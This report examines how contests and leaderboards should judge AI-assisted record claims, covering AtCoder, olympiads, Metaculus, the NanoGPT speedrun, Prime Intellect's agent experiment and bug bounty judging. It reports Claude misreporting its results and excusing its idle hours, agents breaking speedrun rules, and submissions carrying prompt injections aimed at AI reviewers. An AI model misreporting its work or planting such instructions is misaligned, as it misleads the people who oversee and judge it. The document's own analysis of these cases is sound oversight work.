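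In December 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent became the first agent to win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, finishing ahead of 804 people. It needed special permission to enter because AtCoder forbids everyone else to use its method. In four hours, it made 4,773 calls to two language models and chose among the programs they wrote. The win is good evidence of what an agent can do at a reported cost of $1,300, but weaker evidence that the agent would beat people who could use the same method. Sakana AI also calculated that the agent's rating across all its contests would have placed it 66th among active users.

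The contest was no longer close by the July 2026 finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won the heuristic division by a wide margin, although the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, where programs must give exact answers, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The best person scored 4,300, and no person solved the third or fifth problem.

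AtCoder ran these AI entries as exhibition matches too. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. The format suits a final with invited players because the public can compare the AI directly with the players, who still have their own contest.

The 2025 rule for ordinary contests had meanwhile stopped working. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some chat services had begun to write a program and repeatedly test and improve it in response to an ordinary prompt. Users could not easily tell whether a service was doing this, so an entrant might break the rule without knowing it.

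From 29 August 2026, AtCoder banned generative AI in short heuristic contests, with exceptions for translation and certain code-completion tools. It doesn't expect increasingly strict bans to work for long, because fewer and fewer people will write much code without AI. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) describes a possible replacement in which entrants could use only an official AI service with a fixed credit limit. This seems the best answer so far to the fear that entrants could win by outspending others on AI. Everyone would get the same help, and AtCoder would hold the usage records. Entrants at home could still secretly use another model, but they would gain less from it than under a complete ban.

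### Who marked the papers

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of them for 35 points, the gold medal threshold. The Olympiad's coordinators, who mark the contestants' papers, graded Google DeepMind's proofs. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's, and OpenAI published the proofs so that others could check them.

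Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which is not public. He worked for a rival of OpenAI, but he had a point about the medal. A former medallist can tell whether a proof is right, but the scheme determines how many points are deducted for a small gap, and losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold. The objection is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI's model solved five problems, since anyone qualified could read the proofs.

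In the official grading, the coordinators confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but they did not examine the system or process behind them. Graders can't tell from a finished proof how many drafts the system discarded or whether a person chose among them.

Two months later, a similar question arose at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and Google's solved 10 under the organisers' guidance. Willison (2025) tried to find out whether the models could run the code they wrote, which lets a programmer catch mistakes before submitting. An OpenAI researcher confirmed only on 27 September, ten days after the announcement, that its system could run code but had no internet access. Human teams may also run their code, so this was not an unfair advantage, but readers needed to know this to judge the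 result.

AI developers often report that their systems worked under the same limits as people. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that the system had the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the students. Those limits do not cover computing power, which can decide the result. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model in the same project scored 291 by itself and 468 with a procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and refines solutions. The gold threshold was 438.3, so a reader who knew only the model's name could not predict whether it would reach gold.

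### People and bots in one forecasting table

The forecasting site Metaculus ranks people and bots together in its seasonal Metaculus Cup. Entrants estimate the probabilities of about fifty future events, such as an election result. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, during the summer Cup, a bot led with 661 points and a person was second with 621. AI systems finished in the top two places. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of a report in The Economist, presented this as a victory over people.

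Luck has a large effect over fifty questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. If those ten entrants were equally good and chance alone decided their final order, bots would take both of the top places with probability

5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 22%.

The result is therefore consistent with the best bots having merely caught up with the best people. A separate Metaculus comparison from the same summer supports that reading. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals individually ranked above every bot.

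A bot's position also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a bot that ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among them the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half. Most people don't have time to follow fifty questions for months, but a bot can answer them all. A shared table should therefore show how many questions each entrant answered. An organiser can also run a shared competition and a separate one for bots, as Metaculus does with a $50,000 bot tournament over roughly the same months as the Cup.

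### Four records out of 77

The NanoGPT speedrun has an open leaderboard, and its record history lists the contributors. In an April 2026 study, METR counted 36 contributors to the 77 records. Four records credit an agent alongside a person. The agents were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all specialised research systems built by teams.

A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified every record by the depth and origin of its idea. The four agent records were shallow or moderate, and all used or adapted existing ideas. Aster, for example, improved how a kernel reads memory. Four records are too few to show that agents are less original than people. About a third of the records since January 2025 introduced an idea invented in the speedrun, so four records drawn at random from that period would include no such idea about 20% of the time, because (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. METR also found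 that the agents' records were much like recent human ones.

The history leaves out facts needed to interpret the agents' records. Suppose an agent cut one second from the training time. The published entry could look the same whether the agent succeeded on its third idea for $50 or spent $50,000 and failed 5,000 times first. Other laboratories could expect similar results from the agent in the first case, but in the second the record is mainly evidence of what a large budget can buy. The entry also might not show whether the person credited beside the agent supplied the idea and rejected the agent's bad ones, or only submitted the record.

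Human records have some of the same gaps, since few people publish their failures. A contributor who used a coding assistant without mentioning it also counts as a person working alone, so AI played a part in at least four records. The origin of an idea is also uncertain, because the speedrun's code is public and a model may have learned from it in training.

### Ten thousand runs and a hundred interventions

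Prime Intellect disclosed much more about its May 2026 experiment. For two weeks, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) worked on the speedrun's optimizer track, where the fewest training steps win. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

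The company's staff intervened about 100 times. Usually they only asked what an agent was doing, but they also stepped in when an agent broke the speedrun's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. The agents had settled for beating the 3,500-step starting point until an important early message from the staff reminded them to keep improving on each new record, which was already in their written instructions.

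Even restarting an agent could lead it to a new idea. Claude often stopped work and waited for directions. After staff restarted it once, it looked through the speedrun's latest public proposals and found Contra-Muon, an optimizer by a contributor called nilin, which became part of its best recipe. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals while working, so Claude found Contra-Muon mostly because staff had restarted it. Prime Intellect calls this an unfair advantage over Codex.

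Before the last round, people had overtaken both agents. The staff restarted the agents with access to the newer human methods, and the agents took the lead by combining and tuning them. About 20 steps of Claude's final result came from removing components that hurt performance. Keller Jordan, who created the track, had reminded the company to run such pruning rounds.

In another round, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of these beat the baseline. Bakouch, who worked on the project, reported in July that later runs had also combined published methods without producing a new optimizer. These results apply to particular models under particular instructions, and most people would probably fail the same test if given a few days. The agents may also have discarded good ideas too early, because they often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the basic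 learning rate. Still, the record of 2,930 steps shows skill at search and combination, and the people who invented the methods deserve a share of the credit.

Claude credited nilin in a thank-you note that Prime Intellect published, calling nilin's methods the "backbone" of its recipe. It also wrote that it had read nilin's blog post "probably thirty times". Anyone with a log of Claude's web requests could check that claim.

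### Why logs matter more than summaries

Some of Claude's other statements were wrong. When asked about the novelty round, it reported that Codex had never repeated a result with different seeds. Codex had, but Claude had searched for file names ending in "_s1" or "_s2" and missed the ones ending in "_seed1234".

The monitoring agent that overlooked Codex's best run was also running Claude. It reported that Opus led by 77 steps when Codex was one step ahead. Nobody had told it to leave out runs that were not yet in the shared repository, and it included some of Opus's in the same report.

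When the staff asked Claude to write about its idle hours, it also denied that it had wasted the time. It described itself as "waiting for the user to come back", although its instructions were to continue without the user.

Prime Intellect suspects that Claude overvalues its own work, but calls this part of its write-up mostly an impression. A few examples can't distinguish bias from careless searching, but an adjudicator doesn't need to know which it was. The training logs contained the repeated seeds and Codex's better result, and the timestamps showed when Claude had stopped. An agent's summary is useful for finding the relevant logs, but the adjudicator should take the figures from files that the training program writes where the agent can't edit them.

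### What an entry should disclose

Sakana AI comes close to a good standard in its account of its AtCoder win. It names both language models and their settings, gives the number of calls to each, states the total cost and links to the agent's logs. It is less specific about what people contributed, mentioning that knowledge of the field was built into the agent but not listing it. OpenAI disclosed less about its 2026 victories. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher compared the model to GPT-5.6 and described a small program around it that increases the computation spent on each problem. The researcher didn't say how much computation was used, so readers can't tell whether a win cost hundreds of dollars or millions.

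A record claim with substantial help from AI should come with six pieces of information.

| Item | What the entrant states | What an adjudicator can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and surrounding software | The provider's usage records, or everything if the organiser supplies the model |
| Human direction | All messages to the agent, and who chose the main ideas | Messages in a complete log, but not advice given elsewhere |
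| Compute | Chip hours and model fees, including failed work | Bills, which establish a minimum |
| Attempts | Every run and candidate, including those never submitted | The exact number if all runs use the organiser's machines, otherwise a minimum |
| Sources | Papers, code and earlier entries the agent opened | Web and file logs, but not what the model learned in training |
| Responsible person | Someone who answers for the entry | Identity and contact details |

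Entrants can easily understate their compute and attempts by leaving out a second account or a week of failed work. Organisers get better figures by running the tests themselves. ISUCON's organisers carried out all 37,568 benchmark runs on their own system, so they know how often each team tried, apart from any private tests. Prime Intellect's August verifier gives similar control over official attempts.

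The number of interventions is a poor measure of how much people directed an agent's work. In the May experiment, dozens of questions about progress probably mattered less than the restart that led Claude to Contra-Muon. Entrants should therefore list routine checks, corrections and new ideas separately, and publish the messages so that others can dispute how they were classified.

Logs record which sources an agent opened, but not how much they helped. Bakouch described a planned benchmark that would measure this by testing agents with no outside access, with research papers only, and with full access to the web and other people's records. If an agent does well only with full access, its record probably relies heavily on recent public work. The comparison can't show what the model had already learned in training.

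Entrants should file these details before they know their final score. Otherwise they can decide how much to reveal after seeing whether the result is impressive. ARC Prize (2025) similarly requires entrants to share their solution code before seeing their final place. Filing first would also have answered Willison's question about OpenAI's tools on the day of the announcement. Small contests without prizes could ask only for the model and the responsible person, and request the rest when an entry reaches the top.

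The record should name the agent as well as the person. METR could count the four agent records only because the speedrun's history named the agents. But a person should be responsible for the entry, because an agent can't return prize money or lose its reputation, and its operator may have replaced it by the time somebody finds a fault. That person should be free to credit the agent with the ideas. If nobody will take responsibility, the organiser can list the entry as unverified, but should not let it replace the current record.

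## How should rules be written, changed and appealed?

A person who answers for an agent's entry needs to know in advance what the rules forbid. Parameter Golf's rules, as documented on Mintlify, set an exact size limit of 16,000,000 bytes per entry, with a warning that this differs from 16 mebibytes (16,777,216 bytes). The documentation was vaguer about how much tuning entrants could do beforehand on other machines. Entrants could search for better architectures and settings, but they couldn't try thousands of seeds and report the best without saying so. The documentation's guidance on cases in between was "There is no perfectly clean line", and the organisers kept the right to disqualify runs "not in the spirit of the challenge".

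Legal scholars call a provision like the size limit a rule and one like "the spirit of the challenge" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, while a judge does it for a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, but a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court must later decide whether 60 was excessive on a particular road.

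A rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or predict how a judge will. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better when the same situation comes up often. If, for example, an organiser needs 40 hours to write and test a precise rule and five minutes to apply it to an entry, while a standard takes two hours to write and 45 minutes to apply, the rule takes less total time after 57 entries. For the 2,000 entries that Parameter Golf received, the rule would take about 207 hours in total and the standard about 1,500.

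Agents increase the number of entries, which favours rules. But they also weaken one advantage of rules, that their writers can usually ignore rare cases. In a contest, an entrant who finds a rare case that raises the score will submit it, and other agents may copy it within days. A contest therefore needs precise rules for ordinary entries and a standard for cases the rules don't cover.

### What real rules leave to discretion

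OpenAI's terms for Parameter Golf gave the company almost complete discretion. Its decisions were "final and binding", and entrants agreed to "waive any right to claim ambiguity". The leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only". OpenAI could enforce a provision it had previously chosen not to enforce, so entrants couldn't safely assume it would accept an entry because it had accepted a similar one. Lawyers presumably wrote these clauses to prevent lawsuits. The organisers were more open in practice. According to the documentation on Mintlify, people should raise "disqualification challenges" on the entry's public page.

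GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reserved the right in the rules of its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* to change the judging criteria "at any time without notice". Participants could therefore meet every published criterion and still lose under one that nobody had told them about.

CAR-bench, a 2026 contest for AI agents, started from the opposite principle. It permitted any approach "unless explicitly prohibited", including agents that check their own work and try again. But it prohibited agents from checking their answers against the official metrics and repairing them before scoring, because agents had to produce "genuine responses". These rules clearly allow an agent to check whether it followed the user's request and clearly forbid it to run a copy of the scorer, but the organisers would have to decide about an agent whose private checklist happens to resemble the metrics.

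Organizers of security audit contests, in which people compete to find flaws in a program, have had to think harder about their rules because every decision affects someone's pay. CodeHawks' *How to Determine a Finding Validity* gives entrants 48 hours from the start of a contest to ask about anything unclear. The sponsor's answers then go into the written specification, which becomes "the ultimate standard" for the contest. But the same page leaves final determinations to the judge's discretion, so the specification is somewhat less decisive than that phrase suggests.

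A question period is still a good idea because it settles doubts before anyone has invested much, but it can't settle doubts that arise later. In Parameter Golf, for example, the dispute over caches reached a critical point more than a week after the contest opened.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, can tell participants which reading of their rules will prevail. A project on the platform Immunefi can state that it follows "Primacy of Rules" or "Primacy of Impact". Immunefi's *The Bug Bounty Program Is Law* explains that if a researcher finds a critical flaw in software the project forgot to list, the report is out of scope under Primacy of Rules and in scope under Primacy of Impact.

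The choice between following the rules' text and following their purpose can cost the researcher money. Immunefi's *What Is Primacy Of Impact?* reports that projects have occasionally fixed a reported flaw and then refused to pay because the affected program wasn't on the list of those covered. A project may still prefer the certainty of a rules-based programme, as the software project Firedancer did in the contest described in Immunefi's *Audit Comp*. Either choice is fairer than deciding after a dispute has begun. Organisers who judge record claims could likewise state in one sentence whether the text or the stated purpose takes precedence when they conflict.

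### Rulings on entries already submitted

Any standard is a little retroactive when it is first applied, because the entrant learns what it means only after acting. Applying a new rule to old entries has the same effect, with less warning.

Entrants who relied on the text have a serious complaint. They can only obey what they can read, and they may have spent weeks and a good deal of money on a method that the rules allowed. The organiser wrote the rules and could have written them better. If it can always correct its mistakes at the entrants' expense, it has less reason to be careful, and it can use that power selectively against people it dislikes.

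Other entrants read the same rules, noticed the same gap and left it alone because using it would have defeated the purpose of the contest. If the judges let the exploit stand, those entrants lose because they showed restraint. In the next contest they will look for gaps first, which takes little effort with an agent. Leaderboard readers also have an interest, because they never agreed to the rules and take a record as a statement about what a method can do. If that statement is false, it misleads them even when the entrant acted in good faith.

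These arguments mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The need for a truthful ranking is a strong reason to correct a score at any time. If an entrant relied on the text of the rules, that is a strong reason not to call them a cheat, and perhaps a reason to cover some of their costs. Parameter Golf had $1 million in computing credits from the cloud company Runpod, so it might have been able to give a modest new grant to people whose method it had just banned. The ruling on hashed caches was easy to justify as a correction to the ranking, because those scores weren't calculated from valid probabilities.

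An entrant's argument that they relied on the rules is strongest when the organiser approved the method beforehand and weakest when the entrant suspected a problem and didn't ask. The documentation on Mintlify included a promise of "no penalty for asking questions before submitting". Prize money is the hardest part to settle because someone else may have a claim to it. If the rules clearly allowed the winning method, the organiser should consider paying both that entrant and the best entrant who followed the rules' purpose, because the organiser made the drafting error.

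Once an adjudicator has decided that an entry has a problem, there are four main remedies.

*Removing the record* is right if the score is false. The organiser should leave the entry's page online with the reason for the removal, because agents that find a high score without the ruling will copy the method. Removal can also turn out to be wrong. Twin Galaxies restored Billy Mitchell's scores to its historical database almost six years after deleting them.

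*Keeping the record with a note* suits a fault that affected the competing entries about equally, such as the slightly high loss in the NanoGPT speedrun's records 22 to 25. People and programs often copy only the score, so the note should be a column in the table that anyone who downloads the scores also gets.

*Moving the record to another table* works when the result is real but answers a different question. It doesn't correct a false score. Parameter Golf had a non-record track for unusual approaches, where OpenAI chose its favourites mainly for technical interest. Half the ranked entries in that track still beat the contest's starting model, and the best scored 1.12.

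*Closing the loophole only for the future* honours the rules that entrants relied on, but it can leave a record that nobody can beat without the banned method. Suppose that method improves the score by 0.05 bits per byte, and a new record must beat the old one by about 0.003. Entrants would need roughly 17 minimum-size improvements before any of them could claim a record again. An organiser who chooses this remedy should therefore start a new series of records from the best unaffected entry.

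### How many entries people can check

Organisers have little time for careful rulings when hundreds of entries arrive in a day. OpenAI found that it couldn't inspect every Parameter Golf submission by hand and keep the leaderboard up to date, so it built an internal bot, based on its coding agent Codex, that monitored new submissions and flagged some for people to review. OpenAI's account gives no error rates for the bot.

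Suppose 500 entries arrive in a day and 25 of them are invalid. The bot flags 90% of the invalid entries and 5% of the valid ones. It produces about 23 correct flags and 24 false ones, and misses two or three invalid entries. A person who spends half an hour on each flag needs about 23 hours, instead of the 250 it would take to read all 500 entries.

More than half of the flagged entrants would be innocent, even though the bot is right about nearly 95% of all entries. The proportion depends heavily on how common invalid entries are:

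| Invalid entries among 500 | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 4.5 | 24.8 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 25 (5%) | 22.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 100 (20%) | 90 | 20 | 10 | 82% |

A flag should therefore lead to a review and never directly to a rejection.

The bot misses few exploits, but an exploit raises the score, so the missed ones are likely to be near the top of the leaderboard. A person should check every entry that would become a record, whether or not the bot has flagged it.

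Copying makes the number of misses less predictable. If the 25 invalid entries are five ideas submitted five times each, the bot will tend to catch or miss all the copies of an idea together. It still misses 2.5 entries on average, but on 59% of days it misses none, and on the other days it misses at least five that appear to confirm one another.

### How well language models do this work

The best recent figures come from security reports, which resemble record claims because the person submitting one gains if a reviewer believes it. Elastic, a software company, describes how it handles bug bounty reports in *Agents vs. agents* (2026). It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report, so reviewing them all by hand would take one engineer roughly six months of full-time work.

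Elastic's system costs about $2 per report. A language model assesses whether the report describes a real flaw that an attacker could use. A separate review then reaches its own conclusion before taking the first assessment into account. If the two conclusions differ fundamentally, the case goes straight to a person. The system can also rebuild the affected software on a temporary machine and try the attack, which costs between $0.80 and $4.90. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw.

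On 764 old reports, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach because most reports to such programmes are worthless. If people reject 80% of them, a program that rejects everything will match their decisions 80% of the time. Elastic also tuned the system's instructions on an archive of more than 3,300 reports, which probably included these 764.

Precision, presumably the share of the system's acceptances that a human also accepted, is a more useful figure. On a sample of 300 reports, it rose from 52% to 68% over five rounds of tuning, so nearly a third of the acceptances were still wrong by the engineers' standard. Rejecting a genuine flaw is the more dangerous error for a security team, but Elastic does not publish the share of genuine flaws that the system rejects. A person makes the final decision on every report.

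Elastic found that early versions of its system adopted the report's own description of the problem without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. A Parameter Golf entry with "Record" in its title and a table of passed checks could lead an AI reviewer to make the same mistake. An organiser can reduce this risk by having the reviewer judge the code before it sees the title, the claimed score or the entrant's explanation.

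The submission may also contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, such as a comment in the code that tells a language model to approve it. Elastic assumes this will sometimes work. Its agent can only write an internal recommendation and doesn't have the password needed to answer a report.

There is much less evidence on contest entries. Automated reviewers made mistakes on both Terminal-Bench and Parameter Golf, but those few cases don't give a reliable error rate. An organiser can measure the error rate by adding entries with known faults, and honest but unusual ones, to the automated reviewer's queue.

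### How audit contests judge overlapping claims

Code4rena ran contests to find flaws in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that often control large sums of money. More than 100 people took part in an average contest, according to Code4rena, and many of them reported the same flaws.

Code4rena's *Judging criteria* separated validity from quality. A report could be true and still earn nothing because it was incomplete or greatly exaggerated the danger. Two reports counted as duplicates if they had the same root cause, meaning that one reasonable fix would stop both attacks. This test would also work well for leaderboards. If one correction to the scoring would remove the gain from ten entries, an adjudicator can decide all ten together and publish a single explanation.

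Finders of the same flaw shared the reward. By the formula that Code4rena published, if *n* people reported a high-risk flaw, each received

10 × 0.85^(*n* − 1) / *n*

shares of the prize pool, with a 30% bonus for the report chosen for publication. A sole finder got 10 shares, each of two finders 4.25 and each of three 2.41. The factor of 0.85 was there to discourage people from reporting a flaw through several accounts.

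The scoring penalizes the use of extra accounts only when nobody else has found the flaw. Leaving the bonus aside, a sole finder who uses two accounts gets 8.5 shares instead of 10. But if one other person has reported the flaw, a second account raises the cheat's total from 4.25 shares to 4.82. With nine other finders, using four accounts instead of one nearly doubles the cheat's total, from 0.23 to 0.44. The temptation was small because such common flaws paid little. Judges could also reject direct copies, although an agent can easily describe one flaw in four different ways.

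Code4rena put the burden of proof on claimants. Its *Submission guidelines* treat proof as insufficient if the judge has to do extra research or programming to confirm the claim. In most contests on the widely used Ethereum type of contract, a serious finding needed a working demonstration that ran in the supplied test program. In 2025, Zellic, the security company that had bought Code4rena, added judging during contests and an option to make such demonstrations mandatory. It presented these as essential features of any such platform, not as a response to AI.

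Other rules were plainly a response to AI. Code4rena could suspend accounts without notice for large amounts of spam, including "LLM-generated nonsense", and demanded stronger proof for findings based on automated tools. It also ran Zellic's AI auditor, V12, on every contest's code and normally published the results within two days. Anything V12 had found counted as already known and earned no reward. This is a good way to pay people only for flaws that a readily available agent misses. But entrants who spent the first two days on flaws V12 had found were not paid for that work, so the organiser should publish such results before the contest opens.

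Platforms differ on whether to penalise AI use itself or poor reporting. CodeHawks warns that it will probably invalidate reports it suspects of relying "solely or primarily" on AI. Immunefi prohibits AI-generated reports that lack the required information about a flaw's impact. Immunefi's rule is better because a judge can check whether that information is missing but can only guess whether AI wrote the text.

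Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close. It planned to finish the contests already running, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026). AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026) gives no reason for the decision, so the closure is not evidence that these rules failed or that AI reports overwhelmed the judges.

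### Limits, appeals and precedents

Capping submissions takes the organiser almost no effort. A 2026 hacking contest by the Zero Day Initiative closed registration after 80 entries and allowed each company only one. This limits the judges' workload, but it favours whoever registers fastest.

Code4rena's *Signal metrics* describe a subtler system that tied each person's limit to the share of their past serious reports that judges had accepted:

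| Past reports accepted | Reports per contest | With verified identity and tax details | Appeal comments, if verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20%, or fewer than three reports | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 40% or more | 10 | No limit | No limit |

This gives anyone who wants to keep competing a reason to avoid careless reports. It is hard on talented newcomers, so people who ranked in the top 50 on certain rival platforms could ask for a higher limit. Even the lowest limit, one report, did little against an operator with a hundred unverified accounts. Code4rena does not report how much the limits reduced spam.

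Entrants had 48 hours to object to preliminary decisions. Until January 2026, only people with a special status could do so. From then on, Code4rena let anyone with a verified identity and at least one report in the contest comment, within the limits in the table. The judge read the comments but didn't have to answer each one, and the decisions after that were final. For penalties other than those for spam, Code4rena required two more judges to agree, which is sensible because a penalty could end someone's access to the site.

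Code4rena allowed no new evidence in an appeal. That rule is reasonable if the claimant knew from the start what to prove. It would be unfair to an entrant accused by a bot of using an exploit, because honest entrants can't anticipate every accusation and will often need a new run to answer one.

Giving good reasons for decisions also takes time. On the audit platform Sherlock, a lead judge focuses on the controversial findings and explains every judgment in writing before the period for escalating disputes begins. The lead judge gets three days for a contest with 500 findings. If half of them were controversial, working eight hours a day would leave just under six minutes for each.

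Public precedents can reduce judges' work by turning a decision under a standard into a rule for later cases. In autumn 2023, a panel that Code4rena called its Supreme Court ruled on several recurring disputes. One decision confirmed that a frequently reported weakness in a common token function was not a valid vulnerability. Judges could then reject such reports without repeating the argument, although Code4rena does not publish how many disputes this prevented.

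Parameter Golf had no such collection of rulings. For much of the contest, an entrant called notapplica and their coding agent partly made up for this with a bulletin that tracked major events and explained leading methods. OpenAI reports that participants' own review tools also helped less experienced entrants avoid common invalid approaches. An official list would have been more dependable, especially for agents, which could have read it before every submission.

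An appeal is worth more if the person hearing it has nothing to gain from the result. In Code4rena's bug bounties, the sponsor who would have to pay for a flaw also judged whether it was valid. A researcher could appeal to judges appointed by Code4rena, and their decision was binding, but the appeal needed the sponsor's permission, so a sponsor acting in bad faith could block it. A small leaderboard could do better at little expense by asking a maintainer of another leaderboard to hear its appeals.

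### Deposits and rewards

Code4rena also required a deposit of 25 USDC, about $25 in digital currency, with each bug bounty report. It returned the deposit if the flaw was real and kept it if the report was invalid. This makes mass spam expensive, since a thousand invalid reports would cost about $25,000.

The $25 deposit does much less to deter reports that are merely unlikely to be right. If a valid report earns $5,000, a gambler makes money on average whenever the chance of success is above about 0.5%. To discourage reports with less than a 20% chance, the deposit would have to be $1,250, which many honest people couldn't afford to risk. Code4rena does not report what effect the deposit had. For a contest without prize money, even $25 would probably drive away more hobbyists than spammers.

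A milder penalty is to count accuracy in the ranking. GSMA used the success rate only to break ties, so failed attempts rarely affected the ranking. The AI Cyber Challenge went further and multiplied points by accuracy, but it still received bursts of invalid claims.

Organisers can also pay people to report exploits instead of using them. Bug bounties have long done this for security flaws. They find real problems, but they also attract reports from people who hope to be paid for very little work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. SRLabs reports that they wanted to reduce low-quality submissions and the work of checking them.

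Reports of leaderboard exploits should be easier to check than reports of security flaws, because an organiser can require a demonstration. This could be a program that plainly does nothing useful but gets an excellent score when the official scorer runs it. For the hashed caches, a program that gave every possible token a probability of 98% would have been enough. Reports without a working demonstration could go to the bottom of the queue.

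To persuade a purely selfish entrant to report an exploit, the reward must at least match what they would expect to gain by using it. If first place pays $10,000 and using the exploit gives them a 30% chance of winning and keeping the money, the reward would have to be at least $3,000. Many people would report it for much less. In Parameter Golf, leon2k2k2k published the analysis that invalidated a group of entries including his own, though nobody had offered to pay for it.
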